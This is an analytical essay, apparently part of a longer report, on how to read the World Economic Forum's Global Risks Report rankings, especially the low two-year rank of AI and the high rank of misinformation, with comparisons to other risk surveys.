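Even a list drawn up with no foresight would almost certainly include some risks that later materialized, and its defenders could cite those. Counting only successes in the top five helps, but only if someone also counts the top-five risks that didn't materialize and the lower-ranked ones that did. Defenders who choose their examples afterwards can leave out both.

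Single misses prove little about a forecaster's judgement. If a forecaster correctly gives each of 20 independent events a 5% chance, there is a 64% chance that at least one will happen. Critics can then call that event a failure, although the forecaster made no mistake. The low ranks of infectious disease and interstate conflict are therefore weak evidence against the respondents' judgement. A fair audit would fix the events and thresholds in advance and follow every risk through many editions, but changes to the survey's list of risks and its questions would make this difficult.

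Changes in rank after a crisis are more informative. In each of the following cases, respondents raised a risk once it was already in the news. Infectious diseases rose from tenth place for impact in the 2020 edition to first in the next, as Down To Earth's *Infectious diseases bigger global threat than climate change* (2021) reports. The cost-of-living crisis topped the two-year list in the 2023 edition, after prices had already risen sharply. "Geoeconomic confrontation" reached first place after a year of what the World Economic Forum calls "heightened uncertainty over trade policy".

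Børge Brende, the Forum's president, described this tendency in an article that Knutson quotes. He wrote that people often see the risks most visible to them, through personal exposure or media coverage, as the most threatening, while other risks "tend to go unnoticed". Wynes and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the correlation of 0.48 between ratings of likelihood and impact in their survey of scientists. Respondents may rely on the availability heuristic, judging an event more likely if examples come to mind easily. They add that the correlation could also arise without this bias, because a more harmful risk is more likely to affect several countries, which was part of the survey's definition of a risk "occurring".

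Reacting to the news can be reasonable. A trade war that has already begun is good evidence about the next two years, and people learned from COVID-19 how much damage a pandemic could do. But an early warning is most useful before the danger is obvious, and these cases suggest that the rankings reflect current crises better than they predict new ones.

### Why beliefs are worth measuring even when they are wrong

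The strongest case for the survey is that its respondents' fears influence their decisions. Wynes and colleagues accept that even experts forecast badly, but argue that surveying them is useful when they are also decision-makers. Executives' fears affect where they invest, and senior scientists' fears affect what they study. Wynes and colleagues cite research finding that businesses that see themselves as more exposed to natural hazards spend more on adapting to them. Garschagen and colleagues add that countries and companies are unlikely to act together against a danger unless they agree that it is urgent.

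On this view, the survey's errors are informative too. The modest ranks of infectious diseases in January 2020 were a poor guide to the coming year, but they showed that pandemics were not among respondents' main concerns. A health official seeking more money for preparedness could have used them to judge how much persuading was left to do.

This argument also has limits. The Forum's published profile of respondents doesn't show how senior they are or what budgets they control, so some may have little influence over the risks they rate. Concern doesn't always lead to action, either. Climate change has ranked near the top for years, yet Wynes and colleagues consider the global response inadequate and blame institutional inertia and corporate lobbying, among other causes.

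The rankings may also influence the beliefs they measure. Garschagen and colleagues describe the reports as central to how world leaders and chief executives talk about global risks. If those leaders take a low rank to mean that a danger is small, they may neglect it simply because respondents were focused on other risks the previous autumn.

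## What the AI and misinformation rankings mean

In the 2026 edition, "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th of 33 risks over a two-year horizon. A reader who assumes that a low rank means a small danger could easily dismiss AI. "Misinformation and disinformation", which people often treat as an AI risk, ranked second. Both ranks depend on how the Forum described the risks to respondents.

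### What the two entries cover

The World Economic Forum defines "Misinformation and disinformation" as "persistent false information (deliberate or otherwise)" that spreads widely through media networks and significantly shifts public opinion towards distrust "in facts and authority". The definition doesn't mention AI, so it covers a politician's lie, a forged photograph and an AI-generated video equally. Respondents gave one score for false information from all sources, so nobody can tell how much of it was for AI.

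"Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" covers "intended or unintended negative consequences of advances in AI", including generative AI, for individuals, businesses, ecosystems or economies. Both a biased hiring tool and a war started by a faulty warning system would qualify. The Forum lists no specific harms for AI, although it gives examples such as brain-computer interfaces and quantum computing for the neighbouring entry on frontier technologies. Two respondents who gave the AI entry the same score may have had quite different harms in mind.

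The ranks of both entries have been fairly steady since the 2024 edition.

| Edition | Misinformation, two years | Misinformation, ten years | AI, two years | AI, ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1st | 5th | 29th | 6th |
| 2025 | 1st | 5th | 31st | 6th |
| 2026 | 2nd | 4th | 30th | 5th |

The big change came just before that, when the misinformation entry rose from 16th in the two-year ranking in the 2023 edition, the first to include it, to the top in 2024. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, so AI is a plausible reason for the jump. Carolina Klint of Marsh McLennan, which was a partner in the 2024 edition, gave this explanation in Commercial Risk Online's *AI-driven disinformation tops WEF’s global risk list as elections loom*. But the Forum also expected close to three billion people to vote over the following two years, and elections could have raised concern about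 false information even without new technology.

### How AI got into the 2024 headline

The 2024 edition came out on 10 January 2024. The same day, the Associated Press published Chan's *AI-powered misinformation is the world's biggest short-term threat, Davos report says* (2024), a headline that combines results from two different questions.

In *The Global Risks Report 2024* (World Economic Forum, 2024), "Misinformation and disinformation" ranked first over two years, with an average severity score of 4.7 out of 7. Its definition was the same as in 2026 and didn't mention AI. That year's one-year question used a separate list, which included "AI-generated misinformation and disinformation". This risk came second, chosen by 53% of respondents, compared with 66% for extreme weather.

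Even the 53% may reflect more than concern about false information. This was the only option that named AI, so someone with a different worry about AI in 2024 might have included it in their five choices as the closest match.

The Forum linked the two-year result to AI. Its press release, *Global Risks 2024* (World Economic Forum, 2024), listed "AI-driven misinformation and disinformation" among the concerns that dominated the outlook. An article on its website (World Economic Forum, 2024) attributed the growing concern "in large part" to the potential for bad actors to use AI to spread false narratives. A chart in another article (World Economic Forum, 2024) shortens the one-year option to "AI misinformation".

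AI is also prominent in the report's chapter on false information. The World Economic Forum argues there that easy-to-use AI models "have already enabled an explosion in falsified information" and that people struggle to tell AI-generated material from human work. But the chapter also covers dangers that don't depend on AI, such as governments using the fight against false information as an excuse for censorship.

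In the press release, Zahidi blamed the spread of misinformation on an unstable global order, polarizing narratives, extreme weather and economic uncertainty, without mentioning AI. She didn't connect misinformation to AI in the report's preface either. When she spoke to journalists, though, she emphasized how quickly people can create "synthetic content", often without a label or watermark, and how few people know the risks. Commercial Risk Online quotes her calling this "a very potent mix" ahead of elections.

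The headline was therefore a fair summary of how the Forum interpreted its result, but not of what respondents had rated.

### Why AI ranks 8th, 30th and 5th

In the 2026 edition, "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 8th for the coming year, 30th over two years and 5th over ten. The two-year period includes 2026, so any AI crisis that year would fall within both periods. It therefore makes little sense to read the ranks as a single curve in which respondents expected the danger to recede after 2026 and then return.

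The 8th place comes from the one-year tally, in which about 4% of respondents, or roughly 52 people, chose AI. The other two ranks come from average severity scores, which a small, worried minority can barely raise. In the World Economic Forum's published distribution of scores, fewer than one in ten raters gave AI a 6 or 7 for severity over the two-year period.

Only the two-year and ten-year results are directly comparable. AI's average score was 3.50 over two years and 5.28 over ten, and about half of raters gave it a 6 or 7 for the longer period. Nearly every risk scores higher over ten years, but AI climbed 25 places because its score rose more than most. Its exact position matters less because the scores near it are close. "Societal polarization", ranked ninth over ten years, scored 5.12, only 0.16 points below AI in fifth. AI's rise from sixth to fifth since the previous edition could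 easily be noise.

The World Economic Forum suggests that AI ranked 30th because respondents may see its harm as distant, and may also treat it as part of more immediate risks such as armed conflict or misinformation. Both explanations are the Forum's interpretation. Respondents could explain their one-year choice in a text box, but the published method doesn't mention one for the severity ratings.

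The first explanation has some support. In a separate question about the outlook for technological risks, 32% of respondents expected a calm or stable two years, but only 18% expected a calm or stable decade. That question covered all technology, so the answers are indirect evidence about AI.

The second explanation alone can't account for AI's climb to fifth place. If respondents leave AI-generated falsehoods out of the AI entry over two years, they presumably do so over ten years as well. They must also expect AI to do more of other kinds of harm later, or expect the harm they do count to grow faster than other risks. In the 2024 edition, the World Economic Forum suggested that AI's high ten-year rank reflected the "possible systemic or even existential nature" of the risks.

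When AI fell to 31st in the two-year ranking in the 2025 edition, the World Economic Forum warned against "complacency", citing the speed of change in the field. A reader would therefore be wrong to cite the 30th place as the Forum's own judgment that AI is safe for now.

### One cause spread over several entries

Most of the harms that the Forum discusses in its 2026 chapter on AI also fit under other risks on the list. Deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos, images or recordings, fit under "Misinformation and disinformation". Job losses fit under "Lack of economic opportunity or unemployment", whose definition includes displacement by automation. If a military AI system misread a missile test and set off a war, the war would count as "State-based armed conflict". The main exception is loss of human control over AI systems, which the Forum calls "the ultimate threat to societies" and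 which has no other obvious place on the list.

This overlap can lower AI's rank in both kinds of question. In a tally, it splits the vote. Suppose 20 of 100 respondents think AI will cause the next global crisis. If eight of them choose misinformation, five choose cyber insecurity, three choose armed conflict and four choose AI, the AI entry gets 4% of the vote instead of 20%.

Severity ratings have no votes to split, because respondents can give every entry a high score. The average falls only if people leave out of the AI entry whatever they have already counted elsewhere. Suppose everyone would rate all harm from AI at 4.65, the score of the third-placed risk in 2026, but those who leave out the overlapping harms rate the rest at 3. If *x* is the share of respondents who do this, the average is

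*4.65 − 1.65x*

For the score to fall to AI's actual 3.50, *x* would have to be about 0.70. With these invented figures, overlap could therefore explain a very low rank only if about 70% of respondents divided up the harm in this way.

Some respondents may instead count the same deepfake under both entries, which would raise both scores. The Forum doesn't tell them which to do in its published guidance. Its list works reasonably well for ranking kinds of harm, such as unemployment or war, but less well for ranking a cause like AI, which can contribute to many of those harms.

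### Surveys that ask about AI differently

AI's two-year ranking is different in the EOS, the Forum's survey of business leaders about their own countries. The Forum asked each leader to pick five risks. AI ranked first in Germany, Kuwait and Viet Nam, and in the top five in 20 of the 116 economies. In the United States it ranked fourth, just behind misinformation.

These results are consistent with AI's 30th place. AI was outside the top five in the other 96 economies, and economic worries such as inflation and unemployment topped many national lists. The question also differed, so a German executive might see AI as a threat to German industry but not as one of the worst dangers to the world. The national results are also rough, because 11,000 respondents across 116 economies is an average of about 95 per economy.

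The United Nations has its own *Global Risk Report*, which is easy to confuse with the Forum's because it too draws on about 1,300 respondents. In the 2026 report, published in September, the UN found that concern about AI and frontier technologies had risen sharply, though climate change inaction remained the most important of its 28 risks. According to Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026), respondents rated how likely, severe and imminent each risk was, and how ready international institutions were to deal with it. They ranked AI and frontier technologies 24th of 28 for readiness, meaning they thought institutions were poorly prepared.

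The UN rates likelihood and severity separately, which avoids the ambiguity of the Forum's severity score. But the UN's results can't be used to correct the Forum's AI rank, because the UN combines AI and frontier technologies in one entry while the Forum has two, and the UN's 2026 results are more recent.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts in late 2025 to put probabilities on defined harms from AI, which neither organization asked specialists to do. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing others' anonymous reasoning. For each of 24 AI risks, the experts divided their probabilities among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, over a million deaths, over $100 billion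 in losses, or comparable damage to something less measurable, such as democracy.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if organizations and governments added no further AI safeguards. The highest figure Saeri and colleagues report among the most severe risks is 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. False information was among the five most severe risks. This is more direct evidence about AI's role than the Forum's misinformation rank, because the experts rated false information specifically as a risk from AI.

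The experts' estimates were lower when they assumed safeguards ("pragmatic mitigations"), but they still gave five risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe. False information was not among those five, though all 24 risks stayed above 5%.

Saeri and colleagues describe these probabilities as summaries of what the experts believed, not as calibrated frequencies, and warn that small changes to the definitions of harm could move a risk across the 10% line. The thresholds for a catastrophe may also not be equivalent. A million deaths and a loss of $100 billion both count, but the loss is far less terrible, at only about a thousandth of the world's yearly output. So an expert who thought mainly about money could give a high probability fairly easily.

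The expert panel may also overrepresent people who are worried about AI. People may specialize in AI risks because they already consider them serious, and those willing to complete several rounds of questions may be more worried still. The experts also compared AI risks only with each other, so we can't tell from their answers whether they consider AI more dangerous than extreme weather or war. But their answers do show that people who know the field don't all agree with the 30th-place ranking. At about the time the Forum's respondents were giving AI a low two-year score, the panel saw a substantial chance of catastrophe within five years.

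### Evidence of worry and evidence of harm

By contrast, respondents rank misinformation near the top, and it may do less damage than they fear.

Before the 2024 elections, the World Economic Forum warned that false information "could seriously destabilize" the legitimacy of new governments. Business leaders in countries preparing to vote varied in how concerned they were. In the Executive Opinion Survey results from the same edition, misinformation ranked first in India, but sixth in the United States, 11th in Britain and Mexico, 18th in Indonesia and 22nd in South Africa.

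Two years later, the World Economic Forum described deepfakes as "still a relatively new phenomenon" during the 2024 elections and argued they had since spread and gained influence. On those elections, it cited an essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, published by Harvard's Ash Center, whose title begins "The apocalypse that wasn't". According to the subtitle, AI was everywhere in those elections, but deepfakes and misinformation were "only part of the picture".

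Much of the other evidence in the Forum's 2026 chapter measures concern. The chapter cites a Reuters Institute survey in which 58% of respondents worried about telling true from false news online, up from 54% in 2018, and British research in which 87% worried about deepfakes affecting elections. These figures show that other people share the concerns of the Forum's respondents, but not how many people believed a fake or voted differently because of one. The Forum also lists recent elections in which deepfakes circulated, including those in Ireland, Argentina and the Netherlands, but this doesn't prove that the deepfakes changed the results.

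Counting changed votes would still miss part of the harm. As the Forum points out, once convincing fakes are common, a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as a deepfake. People might then lose trust in true information without believing any particular lie. In the Reuters Institute figures, trust in news fell from 44% to 40% between 2018 and 2025. That is consistent with this danger, but we can't tell from the figures whether false information, AI or something else caused the fall.

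The high rank is also hard to interpret because the entry's definition includes a significant shift in public opinion, and respondents may or may not have accounted for how likely they think such a shift is. The rank is good evidence that respondents worry about false information, but weak evidence of how much harm false information does.

### Rewriting a claim about AI

In the preface to the 2026 edition, Zahidi describes AI as the risk with "the sharpest increase in rank between the short term and the long term". This is accurate, but a reader could wrongly shorten it to "Experts say AI is the world's fastest-growing risk".

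"Fastest-growing" suggests a change over time, but the increase is between respondents' ratings for two periods in the same survey. Since the previous edition, AI has risen only one place on each list. Its increase is the largest by rank, but the World Economic Forum found a larger increase in severity score for "Biodiversity loss and ecosystem collapse", which went from 26th to second. "Experts" is also misleading, because the Forum hasn't published how many of its respondents know much about AI.

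The claim also needs a date. Respondents had all answered by 22 September 2025, and the next edition is due in January 2027. A version that keeps to the data would be:

*In a 2025 survey of people in the World Economic Forum's network, respondents rated the likely impact of harm from AI at 3.5 out of 7 over two years and 5.3 over ten. AI ranked 30th of 33 risks for the shorter period and fifth for the longer one.*
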